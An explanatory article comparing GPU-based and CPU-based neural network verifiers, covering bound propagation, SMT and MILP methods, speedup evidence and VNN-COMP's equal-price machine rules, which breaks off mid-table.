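# Comparing neural network verifiers that run on GPUs with verifiers that run on CPUs

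## The verifiers, the machines and the competition

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network behaves correctly for every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this because the set usually contains too many inputs to try. It might contain every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, or every position from which another aircraft might approach. A verifier is a program that looks for either such a proof or an input for which the network behaves incorrectly. Some verifiers do most of their arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), and others use ordinary processor cores (CPUs). Researchers compare the two kinds in papers and at a yearly competition, mostly by how many tasks each verifier finishes within a time limit, but these comparisons are harder to interpret than they look.

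### The verification task

A very small network is enough to show the task. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and each may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the permitted inputs form a square (with more inputs, a box). Two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. The function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5.

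Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, define the problem using a pre-condition, which describes the permitted inputs, and a post-condition, which describes the acceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that every input meeting the pre-condition leads to an output meeting the post-condition. Verifiers usually do this by looking for an input that meets the pre-condition but breaks the post-condition. If a verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property, and the answer is "UNSAT" (nothing satisfies the description of a failure). If it finds one, the answer is "SAT" and the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier runs out of time without an answer.

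In the small network the property holds, since y never exceeds 2. If the limit were 1.5, the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample, because it gives y = 2. When a task is undecided, the user learns nothing about the network, only that this verifier on this machine needed more time or a better method. A failed search for counterexamples does not show that the property holds either, as Brix and colleagues point out.

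Real tasks also consist of a pre-condition and a post-condition. In image classification, the pre-condition allows every pixel to change by at most ε, and the post-condition requires the predicted class to stay the same. An older, widely used example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One property requires that, when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never rates a strong left or strong right turn as the worst option.

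### Two families of verifier

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the output by passing limits through the layers. In the small network, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This limit is too loose to prove the property, which needs 2.5. A tighter method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 1. When the two lines are added, the x₂ terms cancel, which gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 and hence y ≤ 3. The first calculation is interval bound propagation, which *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes as the fastest and least precise of these methods. The second is the idea behind CROWN and its successors, which also adjust the slopes of the lines to tighten the result.

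When the limits do not settle the task, the verifier splits it. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a ReLU unstable if the current limits allow its input to be either positive or negative. Branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU and treats the two signs as separate subproblems, so that the ReLU is exactly linear in each. In the small network, when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero and y is at most 2. When x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the limit is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. This gives y = 2x₁ in one half and y = x₁ + x₂ in the other, and neither can exceed 2. The proof is complete because y stays below 2.5 in all three subproblems.

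The other family uses a general constraint solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) verifier treats each ReLU as a logical choice, "z ≥ 0 and h = z" or "z ≤ 0 and h = 0", and combines a search over these choices with a solver for the resulting linear constraints. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear optimisation, to ReLUs, and its successor Marabou can also divide the search among parallel workers. A MILP verifier encodes the same choices as a mixed-integer linear program. Each unstable ReLU with input z between l and u gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a to 1 forces h = z, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. A commercial solver such as Gurobi then looks for the largest possible y, and would return exactly 2 for the small network. Because n unstable ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations,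 a good solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one. These solvers run mainly on CPU cores, since each step tends to depend on the one before.

The families overlap. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers combine case splitting with bound propagation. α,β-CROWN, the best-known GPU verifier, relies on bound propagation with branch and bound but switches to a mixed-integer formulation for some smaller networks. NeuralSAT has the outer structure of an SMT solver and learns from each contradiction it meets, but it uses network-specific bounds to detect the contradictions, and it entered the 2026 competition on a GPU machine. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain baseline at the same competition, used CROWN-style bound propagation on a machine without a GPU. Other verifiers, such as nnenum, pass geometric sets through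 the layers and fit neither family well. A verifier's family therefore does not determine its hardware, although the two usually go together.

### CPUs and GPUs

A CPU has a modest number of cores, each of which can run its own program and branch independently. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to GPU programming, a CPU runs a few tens of threads (sequences of operations) at once, each as fast as possible, whereas a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly, for a much greater total output. A GPU devotes more of its chip to arithmetic than a CPU does, and less to fast local storage and control of the program's flow.

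Comparing the number of "cores" in CPUs and GPUs is therefore misleading. The V100, a GPU available to competition entrants, has 5,120 of what NVIDIA (2019) calls CUDA cores, after its programming platform. According to teaching slides from Oregon State University (2025), these are arithmetic units with no control logic of their own, and groups of them carry out the same operation on different numbers. They are well suited to a calculation that does the same thing to every number in a long array, but many of them sit idle when each number needs a different path.

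The GPU also has its own memory, which in most machines is separate from the CPU's and usually much smaller. The V100 has 16 or 32 gigabytes, while the competition's CPU-only machine has 256. In the version of the V100 that plugs into a standard expansion slot, data moves between the chip and its own memory at 900 gigabytes per second, but between the GPU and the rest of the machine at only 32. A verifier therefore gains most when it copies a network to the GPU once and does a lot of work there. NVIDIA, which sells GPUs, claims that a GPU offers far more throughput than a CPU of similar price and power. That claim applies to a fully busy GPU, and how close a verifier comes to that throughput depends on its method.

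### VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. According to Brix and colleagues, researchers founded it because verifiers had become so numerous and specialised that practitioners could hardly tell which to use, and because researchers who published comparisons might put more effort into tuning their own method to the chosen tasks than into tuning the others. In the first edition each team used its own hardware, so the results were not comparable. Since 2021 the organisers have run all the entries themselves on rented cloud machines of roughly equal price, and each team chooses a machine with or without a GPU.

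Each instance in the competition is one verification task, made up of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances that the organisers score together. The 2026 ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, had 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, for a total just under the six hours the rules allow per benchmark.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competition scores verifiers. A verifier earns 10 points for each instance it solves, whether it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. It earns nothing for an undecided instance and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100. If the best verifier solves 180 instances and another solves 90, both without errors, the second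 gets 50. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400, and α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.

Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight whatever its size, so an instance in a small benchmark is worth more than one in a large benchmark. In 2026, a benchmark on safety certificates for control systems had 12 instances and one on sentence classification had 1,080. If the best verifier solved every instance in both, each instance would be worth about 8.3 points of the final score in the small benchmark and about 0.09 in the large one. A GPU that helps with a few instances can therefore change the final score a lot or hardly at all, depending on which benchmarks they are in.

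In 2021 the organisers gave bonus points to the two fastest verifiers on each instance. In 2025 and 2026 speed affected the score only through the time limit, so an answer after one second earned as much as an answer just before the limit. A faster machine still helps a verifier solve more instances within the limit, especially those it would otherwise narrowly miss.

### What a comparison is for

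Running time and the number of instances solved in time both depend on the method, the program that implements it and the machine it runs on. In an invented example, verifier A solves 50,000 subproblems on a GPU machine in 10 seconds. Verifier B computes tighter limits and needs only 500 subproblems for the same instance, but takes 100 seconds on a CPU machine. A is ten times as fast, although B solves a hundredth as many subproblems, each of which takes more work. Now suppose A runs on the CPU machine and solves 250 subproblems per second there. It takes 200 seconds, so B is twice as fast. If B's developers then rewrote their code to run three times as fast, B would be six times as fast as A on that machine, with no change in either method.

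None of these figures is the true one. They answer different questions, and a reader has to know which question is theirs.

The choice of machine affects a comparison of two verification algorithms, even when designers build both into one program and run them on the same machine to control for code quality and machine speed. Verifier A was designed to process many subproblems at once with little computation time, an advantage it loses on a CPU, while verifier B may leave most of a GPU idle. Comparing the number of subproblems instead of the running time removes the effect of machine speed, but it ignores differences in how much computation each subproblem takes.

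An engineer who has a network to check wants to compare tools, meaning verifiers as their developers ship them, run the way a user would run them. Bugs in the code therefore count in this comparison. In the 2026 competition, for example, a new verifier called Agate scored zero after 955 incorrect results, which its developer attributed partly to a late bug in the step that writes out counterexamples. The score was a good reason to be wary of that version, but it is very weak evidence about its method. Brix and colleagues note that the rules let teams tune their verifiers for each benchmark, and that choosing good settings can be highly challenging for anyone without deep knowledge of the tool. An ordinary user should therefore expect somewhat worse results than those in the competition.

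Someone who has to rent the computers wants to know what a fixed budget buys, so they judge the verifier and its machine together. If verifier A's machine and verifier B's machine cost the same per hour, A solves the example instance for a tenth of the money, whether because of its algorithm or its chip. Using machines of equal price suits this purpose, but it is a poor way to compare algorithms because the hardware is deliberately different.

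VNN-COMP's reports differ on whether the competition compares tools or methods. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give its purpose as the fair comparison of verification tools. A year later, Ladner and colleagues wrote of comparing methods "in terms of scalability and speed", although the scoring and the list of machines had not changed. They concluded that the best performers are GPU-enabled bound propagation methods with branch and bound, a description that combines the hardware with the algorithm.

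*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* cites the competition victories of bound propagation tools as a reason for building on that family. This seems a sensible choice for a team with GPUs, but the victories are weaker evidence for a team with only CPUs. α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU machine when it won in 2025 and 2026, and its score does not show how many of the instances it solved it would still have solved without a GPU.

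## Why bound propagation gains from a GPU and constraint solving gains less

A GPU suits uniform arithmetic, which makes up almost all of bound propagation but less of the simplex method that many SMT and MILP verifiers rely on. A verifier's gain from a GPU also depends on the network's size and on how much of the program still runs on the CPU.

### One backward pass through a small network

With a second hidden layer, the small network from the previous section is large enough to show how CROWN works. The inputs x₁ and x₂ still lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer still computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The second layer and the output are

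g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂), g₂ = max(0, h₁ − h₂), and f = g₁ − g₂ + 1.5.

The property to prove is that f is never negative, which is true because its smallest value is 1.5. Interval bound propagation cannot prove this because it computes only the bounds g₁ ≥ 0 and g₂ ≤ 2, which give f ≥ −0.5.

CROWN works back from the output to the inputs, replacing each ReLU with a straight line. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line above it is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the line below it is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the sign of the ReLU's coefficient decides which line to use. A lower limit on the output f needs the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative.

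The input to g₁ is h₁ + h₂, which is never negative, so g₁ simply equals it. The input to g₂ lies between −2 and 2, and g₂ has a negative coefficient, so the upper line (h₁ − h₂)/2 + 1 takes its place. The coefficients of the two second-layer inputs are now 1 and −½, with a constant of 0.5. To express this in terms of h₁ and h₂, the verifier multiplies the row of coefficients by the second layer's weight matrix, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1):

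(1, −½) × W₂ = (½, 1½), so f ≥ ½h₁ + 1½h₂ + 0.5.

The first layer works the same way. Both ReLUs are unstable and both coefficients are positive, so the lower lines apply. With α = 1, h₁ becomes x₁ + x₂ and h₂ becomes x₁ − x₂. Multiplying by the first layer's weights, which happen to be the same matrix, gives

(½, 1½) × W₁ = (2, −1), so f ≥ 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5.

The smallest value of this expression in the square is −2.5, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, which is too low to prove the property. With α = 0, both terms disappear and f ≥ 0.5, which proves it.

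Apart from rounding errors, both limits are valid, and so is the limit from any other α between 0 and 1. The verifier can therefore improve the slopes by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, and stop whenever the limit is good enough. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) shows that this also works for a tighter relaxation with extra constraints, where every choice of slopes and non-negative multipliers gives a valid lower limit on the corresponding linear program. The verifier never has to solve the linear program exactly, because an approximate solution still proves a limit.

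Real verifiers repeat the backward pass for the neurons in the hidden layers, because they need l and u for each ReLU. They stack the coefficient rows for a whole layer into one matrix and multiply it by each earlier layer's weights in turn. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) reports that this takes on the order of n²N³ operations for a network of n layers with N neurons each. For layers of 1,000 neurons, a single product takes a billion multiplications and produces a matrix with a million entries, which can all be computed independently. GPUs do very similar work when they train or run a network.

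### Many subproblems in one batch

Splitting an unstable ReLU changes the limits on its input, and therefore the lines that bound its output, but not the network's weights. So a verifier can stack the rows of coefficients from several hundred subproblems and multiply them all by the same weight matrices.

Xu and colleagues built a verifier around this idea, and α,β-CROWN was later developed from that verifier. The program keeps a list of unsolved subproblems. In each round it takes n of them, splits each into two, bounds all 2n in one batch on the GPU, discards those it has proved and puts the rest back on the list. In their experiments n was 400 for the smallest network and 200 for two larger ones, while the leading LP-based verifiers of the time split one subproblem per round. The program took 100 gradient steps on the original task and at most 10 on each later batch.

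Plain bound propagation is fast, but it does not detect when two splits contradict each other. Xu and colleagues show this with a network that uses two separate neurons to compute max(0, x) − max(0, x), which is always 0. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems, two of which require x to be both negative and non-negative. No input satisfies these two, but bound propagation still computes a lower bound of −1 for each, so the proof fails however long the program runs. A linear-programming solver would reject both subproblems. Xu and colleagues therefore use one, running on the CPU, when the list reaches 12,000 subproblems. α,β-CROWN later built the split conditions into bound propagation itself.

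### The simplex method and separate cores

MILP verifiers split the problem in essentially the same way. To bound a subproblem, the solver lets each 0-or-1 variable take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) proves that fixing a ReLU's variable at 0 in this program is equivalent to setting the ReLU's upper limit to 0. The families differ mainly in how they compute the bound.

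The inputs and neuron values that satisfy a set of linear constraints form a many-sided solid. The simplex method starts at one corner and moves along edges, each time to a neighbouring corner with a better value, until no neighbour is better. Each move, called a pivot, must finish before the method can choose the next one. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) calls the method inherently sequential for this reason.

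The matrices also suit GPUs poorly because they are sparse, meaning most of their entries are zero. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs. With one variable for the input and one for the output of each ReLU, its linear program has 610 variables. The equation for a typical hidden neuron uses 51 of these variables, and a ReLU constraint uses only two or three. *cuPDLP.jl* (2023) identifies solving sparse linear systems as the most computationally demanding part of both the simplex method and its main alternative, the interior-point or barrier method, and as something GPUs do poorly.

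Lu and Yang measured GPU speedups on 383 linear programs from a standard collection. Multiplying the sparse matrix by a vector was more than 100 times as fast on a GPU for some of the larger problems. Barrier methods solve their equations by factorising a matrix. One way of factorising gained much less from the GPU, and another showed little or no clear advantage on average. Factorising also took far more memory. The problems typically occupied about 5 megabytes, and the factorisations needed a further 240 to 480 megabytes.

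SMT verifiers add more decisions to this sequence. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) describes how Reluplex, the procedure at the core of Marabou at the time, handles them. Reluplex uses simplex to find values that satisfy the linear constraints, then checks whether those values also satisfy the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input and output don't match, it changes one of them and resumes the simplex search. After a set number of repairs to the same ReLU, originally 20, it splits the problem into two cases. Two subproblems soon follow different paths through this procedure, so they suit separate CPU cores much better than a GPU.

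Marabou's split-and-conquer mode divides the task into as many parts as there are cores and gives each part a time limit. If a core proves its part, it takes another from the queue. If it runs out of time, it divides the part into four and returns the pieces to the queue with a limit 1.5 times as long. A counterexample in any part ends the search. When the property holds, fewer than a quarter of the solver calls time out, and the work done in those calls is wasted.

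How much Marabou gains from extra cores depends on where it splits the problem. Wu and colleagues compare a split whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose halves take 150 and 160. Both need 310 seconds of computation, but on two cores the first finishes after 300 seconds and the second after 160. In their tests on 680 tasks, Marabou solved 467 on one core. With eight cores and eight times the memory, it solved 554 when it split on ReLUs, but only 416 when it split input ranges. Splitting input ranges worked well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but badly for image networks with hundreds, where halving one input's range fixes few ReLUs as active or inactive.

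A second mode, the portfolio, gives the whole task to every core. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) explains that each core uses a different random seed, so that one may, by chance, finish sooner. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that Marabou's 2021 entry used a more varied portfolio, in which some cores ran Gurobi on a MILP encoding while the others ran Marabou's own search.

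Constraint solving can therefore use a lot of hardware, provided the processors are independent. Wu and colleagues ran split-and-conquer on a cloud service with up to 1,000 workers, using five of the hardest ACAS Xu tasks that Marabou could solve in under two hours on four cores. The running time fell at a steady rate as they added workers, up to more than a hundred, and levelled off only when it was down to a few minutes.

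The same paper contains a rare comparison of the two approaches on equal CPUs, with eight cores each for Marabou and Neurify, which relies heavily on bound propagation. Neurify solved 533 of the 680 tasks, and Marabou's best configuration solved 574. Neurify was much faster on many of the tasks it solved. On the ACAS Xu properties that hold, it proved 133 in a total of 1,438 seconds, while Marabou proved 131 in 53,717 seconds. Both programs have changed a lot since then, but the result suggests that bound propagation was already fast without a GPU, and that its speed did not guarantee more solved tasks.

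### What limits the GPU

GPU memory limits the size of a batch. Xu and colleagues capped theirs at 12,000 subproblems for this reason. Müller and colleagues report that an existing GPU version of CROWN ran out of memory on most of their networks on a 16-gigabyte V100. Their own verifier, GPUPoly, avoids this by splitting a matrix that does not fit into chunks and processing them in turn, which reduces parallelism somewhat.

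A small network gives a GPU too little work to keep it busy. For a layer of 50 neurons, one matrix product in the backward pass takes 125,000 multiplications, or about 24 for each of the V100's 5,120 arithmetic units. The GPU finishes almost at once and then sits idle until its next instruction. Batching subproblems keeps it busy, but only when the task needs many of them, and an easy task may need just a few.

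Many verifiers also use both processors, and the time they spend on the CPU limits how much a faster GPU can help. If a verifier spends 40 of its 100 seconds in Gurobi on the CPU and the rest on the GPU, even an infinitely fast GPU would only reduce the total to 40 seconds.

Two teams met this problem in the 2021 competition, where the GPU machine had a weak CPU. ERAN computed its bounds on the GPU with GPUPoly and then passed linear and mixed-integer programs to Gurobi. Its team wrote in the report by Bak and colleagues that the verifier needs both a fairly strong GPU and a fairly strong CPU, and that on the competition's GPU machine one slowed the other down. α,β-CROWN used Gurobi to tighten the bounds on as many hidden neurons as time allowed and computed the others on the GPU. Its team found this worthwhile on some benchmarks despite the weak CPU, and expected it to help more on a machine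 with a strong GPU and CPU. The organisers later added a machine whose GPU and CPU were more evenly matched.

These remarks make it harder to read the 2021 results as a comparison of GPUs with CPUs. A hybrid verifier on the GPU machine had a GPU but less CPU power, and the scores show only the net effect.

### How much of the speedup comes from the GPU

Xu and colleagues report a speedup of around 30 times over BaBSR, a basic LP-based verifier. They ran every verifier on the same computer, which had an Intel i7-7700K processor and an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti gaming GPU, but BaBSR did not use the GPU. Each verifier had one CPU core and an hour per task. The tasks came from three image classifiers, Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756).

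The paper also tests the two main ingredients separately, namely the optimised slopes and the batches. The average times in seconds were:

| Tasks | BaBSR | Batches only | Optimised slopes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

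With batching alone, the verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR, because fixed slopes gave bounds so loose that processing many subproblems at once achieved little. Optimised slopes alone made it 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR, and adding batching made it another 2 to 9 times as fast. The tighter bounds from optimised slopes improve the algorithm itself, whereas batching helps mainly on parallel hardware. These results don't fully separate the algorithm's effect from the GPU's, because the version without batching also ran on the GPU.

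On the easy tasks, BaBSR needed 585 branches on average and processed about one per second. The new verifier needed 2,589 but processed more than 200 per second, so it finished 44 times as fast.

An appendix reports tests of the new verifier without a GPU. On a single CPU core, it was still clearly faster than BaBSR on these tasks and competitive with a stronger LP-based verifier that used a GPU to choose its splits. With the GPU, it was clearly faster than both. Adding CPU cores helped, though less than proportionally, and eight cores were still far slower than one core with the GPU, especially on Wide and Deep.

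This evidence has two weaknesses. First, BaBSR could use only one core effectively, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the way it depends on Gurobi. Its subproblems are independent, so spreading them over several cores, as Marabou does, might have narrowed the gap. Second, the paper includes another GPU verifier, which bounds subproblems by Lagrangian decomposition. On the hard Base tasks, the new verifier took 634 seconds and the other GPU verifier took 628, though the new one was nearly three times as fast on Deep. Most of the advantage over BaBSR on the hard tasks was therefore common to two quite different GPU methods.

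GPUPoly's figures are much larger and harder to interpret. It computes the same bounds as DeepPoly, a CPU verifier whose relaxation closely resembles CROWN's, and does not split. Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on a machine with a V100 and a ten-core 2.2 GHz Intel Xeon, and DeepPoly on a different machine with a faster 14-core 2.6 GHz Xeon. They report speedups of 190 to 68,000 times. However, the smallest speedup calculated from their median times is about 900, on a network of 3,010 neurons where DeepPoly took 8.3 seconds and GPUPoly took 9 milliseconds. The paper does not explain why this differs from the reported minimum of 190.

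Hardware alone is very unlikely to explain speedups this large. Lu and Yang list the H100, a newer GPU than the V100, as having about 100 times the peak arithmetic speed and about 15 times the memory bandwidth of the 16-thread CPU they used. Much of GPUPoly's speedup must also come from doing less work or organising it better.

GPUPoly stops refining a ReLU's bounds once it finds that the ReLU is stable, because more precision wouldn't change the result. This saves a lot of work on networks trained to be easy to verify, which have few unstable ReLUs, and these networks produced the speedups above 20,000 times. On normally trained networks, the median times give speedups of about 900 to 1,900 times. GPUPoly also packs the non-zero coefficients of image networks into small, dense matrices, while DeepPoly stores each coefficient with its position. Stopping early would save work on a CPU too,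 and denser storage might. The paper doesn't include a CPU version with both changes, so its results can't show how much of the speedup comes from the V100.

A faster form of bound propagation can prove fewer properties. CROWN-IBP, which needs less computation than GPUPoly, took 0.13 milliseconds on the network of 3,010 neurons, about a seventieth of GPUPoly's time on the same GPU, but it proved none of the 9,844 properties, while GPUPoly proved 7,291.

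### Linear programming on GPUs

Solvers that avoid the simplex method have made linear programming on GPUs practical. The best known is PDLP, which began as a CPU program in 2021 and has had GPU versions since 2023. It keeps a trial solution x and a dual variable for each constraint, collected in a vector y. In each step it multiplies the constraint matrix by one vector and the matrix's transpose by another, uses the results to adjust x and y, and clips any value that leaves its permitted range. It never factorises the matrix, and nearly all of its work is matrix-vector multiplication, which GPUs do well. PDLP is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only gradients, and it typically needs more steps than simplex or barrier methods, though each step takes less computation.

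Lu and Yang compare two GPU solvers of this type on an H100 with Gurobi on 16 threads of an Intel Xeon Gold 6248R. At moderate accuracy, and without first simplifying the problems with Gurobi's routine, the better GPU solver finished 379 of the 383 linear programs and Gurobi's barrier method finished 374. The GPU solver was 5.7 times as fast as Gurobi's best method on problems with 1 to 10 million non-zero entries, but Gurobi's barrier method was slightly faster on those with 100,000 to 1 million. When both could use the simplification routine, Gurobi caught up overall at moderate accuracy, and its barrier method was ahead at high accuracy. Lu and Yang acknowledge that an H100 costs far more than the CPU. They also left out every problem with fewer than 100,000 non-zero entries, because factorising those takes little computation.

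An ACAS Xu network has only 13,000 weights, so its linear program falls well below that cut-off. GPUPoly's network for handwritten digits, with six layers of 500 neurons, has about 1.6 million, which puts it in the range where the GPU solver did best. A verifier must also solve thousands of closely related problems. A simplex solver can restart from the previous solution, which is often only a few pivots from the next. A GPU solver would do better to solve many problems at once, which at least one version of PDLP, MPAX, can do.

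Moderate accuracy is less of a drawback in verification than in other uses. Every variable in a verification task has known bounds, so any permitted values of the dual variables give a valid lower bound on the objective, for the same reason that any α does in CROWN. Detecting contradictory splits is harder, because the solver has to prove that no solution exists. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) presents a GPU solver designed to return such proofs as well as solutions, along with 229 infeasible linear programs for testing it.

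Optimisation companies adopted these methods quickly. In 2024, the commercial solvers COPT and FICO Xpress, the open-source solver HiGHS and NVIDIA's cuOpt all added versions of PDLP, and Gurobi announced that it would do the same. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a further improved GPU solver. But *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the best linear-programming solvers as mostly CPU-based.

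No one appears to have published results for a verifier that uses one of these solvers, although such results may exist. Marabou's entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) still lists a CPU as its hardware and split-and-conquer as its form of parallelism. A GPU solver could solve the linear programs inside such a verifier, but the verifier would still have to search over ReLU cases and supply subproblems in large batches to keep the GPU busy. Ideas from verification are also being used in optimisation. For example, *GEAR* (2026) uses linear bound propagation on a GPU to solve general nonlinear problems.

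## How VNN-COMP chooses machines of equal price

Bound propagation and constraint solving run best on different hardware. VNN-COMP includes both, so its organisers chose machines that cost the same to rent per hour.

### From the teams' own computers to the cloud

In 2020, teams ran their verifiers on their own computers, which had between 4 and 40 CPUs and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory, according to Brix and colleagues. A tenfold difference in processors can easily hide the effect of a better algorithm or be mistaken for it.

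For 2021 the organisers considered several platforms and chose Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers by the hour. The competition offered two cloud instance types, which are fixed combinations of processors, memory and sometimes a GPU. The r5.12xlarge had 48 virtual CPUs and 384 gigabytes of memory but no GPU, while the p3.2xlarge had a V100 GPU but only 8 virtual CPUs and 61 gigabytes of memory. Teams supplied scripts to install and run their verifiers, and Bak and colleagues write that the organisers then spent two weeks running the twelve entries.

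Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, list three further machine types: the m5.16xlarge, with more virtual CPUs but less memory than the r5.12xlarge; the g5.8xlarge, with a GPU and a fairly strong CPU; and the t2.large, with 2 virtual CPUs. They give a price of around three dollars an hour for every machine, including both from 2021, except the much weaker t2.large.

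The 2022 rules say the new range offers a CPU, GPU or mixed focus, but give no reasons for the additions. The g5.8xlarge has four times as many virtual CPUs as the 2021 GPU machine, whose CPU the ERAN and α,β-CROWN teams had found too weak, so it was probably added in response to them. The t2.large suited entries with modest needs. Its three users in 2022 included AVeriNN, which its developers called a baseline proof of concept, and FastBATLLNN, which handles a single type of network and entered one benchmark.

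*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) cut the list to the p3.2xlarge, m5.16xlarge and g5.8xlarge, again without giving a reason. FastBATLLNN still ran on a t2.large that year, with the same version of its code as in 2022. The list has not changed since.

Teams have had regular chances to object to the list. The organisers open a public discussion of the rules on GitHub each year, and VNN-COMP's 2025 website also invited comments on a draft and announced a rules meeting. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled another meeting for 2 April 2026, a month before the rules became final. The list is still in use, which suggests that most teams find it acceptable, though a team that strongly objects might not enter.

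### What the three machines offer

The first columns of this table come from the competition's 2025 and 2026 reports. The prices are Amazon's 2022 hourly list prices for renting Linux machines in its Northern Virginia region without a longer commitment.

| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU | Physical cores | CPU generation | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB (2017) | 4 | Intel, 2016 | $3.06 |
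| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 32 | Intel, 2017 or 2019 | $3.07 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB (2021) | 16 | AMD, 2019 | $2.45 |

On these machines, each virtual CPU is one of two threads that share a physical core and its arithmetic units, so 64 virtual CPUs do much less work than 64 separate cores would. The m5.16xlarge comes with either of two generations of Intel processor, so two customers who rent it can get slightly different machines.

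The p3.2xlarge and m5.16xlarge differ in price by about a cent, but the g5.8xlarge costs a fifth less, so the price of an hour on the m5.16xlarge buys about 75 minutes on the g5.8xlarge. If the competition equalised the cost of each attempt exactly, teams on the g5.8xlarge would have about 146 seconds on the 2026 ACAS Xu benchmark instead of 116. The rule therefore slightly disadvantages the GPU verifiers on that machine at these prices.

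Prices also depend on the region and the rental contract. All three machines cost roughly a fifth to a quarter more in Frankfurt than in Virginia, which changes the budget but hardly affects the comparison. The contract can matter more. Amazon sells spare capacity at discounts of up to 90%, provided it can take the machine back at short notice, and the discount varies with demand for each type of machine. Two machines with the same list price can thus cost quite different amounts at the same time. The 2022 report gives the approximate price but no region, date or contract, and the rules in later reports call the hardware equal-cost without giving a price.

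### Price as the common unit

The first argument for matching machines by price is that the alternatives are poor. Core counts are misleading, and peak arithmetic speed would credit a GPU verifier with speed it may be unable to use. Energy is a better candidate because every computer uses it and someone pays for it, but cloud customers usually can't measure it. When CHPC (2021), the University of Utah's computing centre, tested its own machines alongside rented ones, it listed energy use only for its own and cost only for the rented ones.

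Price, on the other hand, is public and is what users of rented machines pay. Machine-learning researchers had already used it to compare hardware. Stanford DAWN ranked entries by the total cost of training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on rented machines. A 2018 entry cost $0.06 on a p3.2xlarge, and the leading entry, from 2019, cost $0.02 on a V100 machine in Baidu's cloud.

DAWN let entrants use machines at any hourly price and compared their total cost, so a cheap machine could win. VNN-COMP instead holds the hourly price roughly constant and counts solved instances. A verifier on the t2.large got no credit for the machine's low price, which in 2022 was about nine cents an hour, or about a thirtieth of the usual price.

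The main objection is that price is a poor measure of computing power. CHPC's results show this even for machines without GPUs. It ran Linpack, a standard test that solves a large system of linear equations, on machines from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The cost per run varied from $0.12 to $2.59, but the machines solved problems of very different sizes, so these figures are not directly comparable. Dividing each cost by the running time gives an hourly price, which can be set against the measured speed:

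| Machine | Price per hour | Speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Google n2h-80 | $2.87 | 2.06 |
| Google c2-60 | $3.14 | 1.90 |
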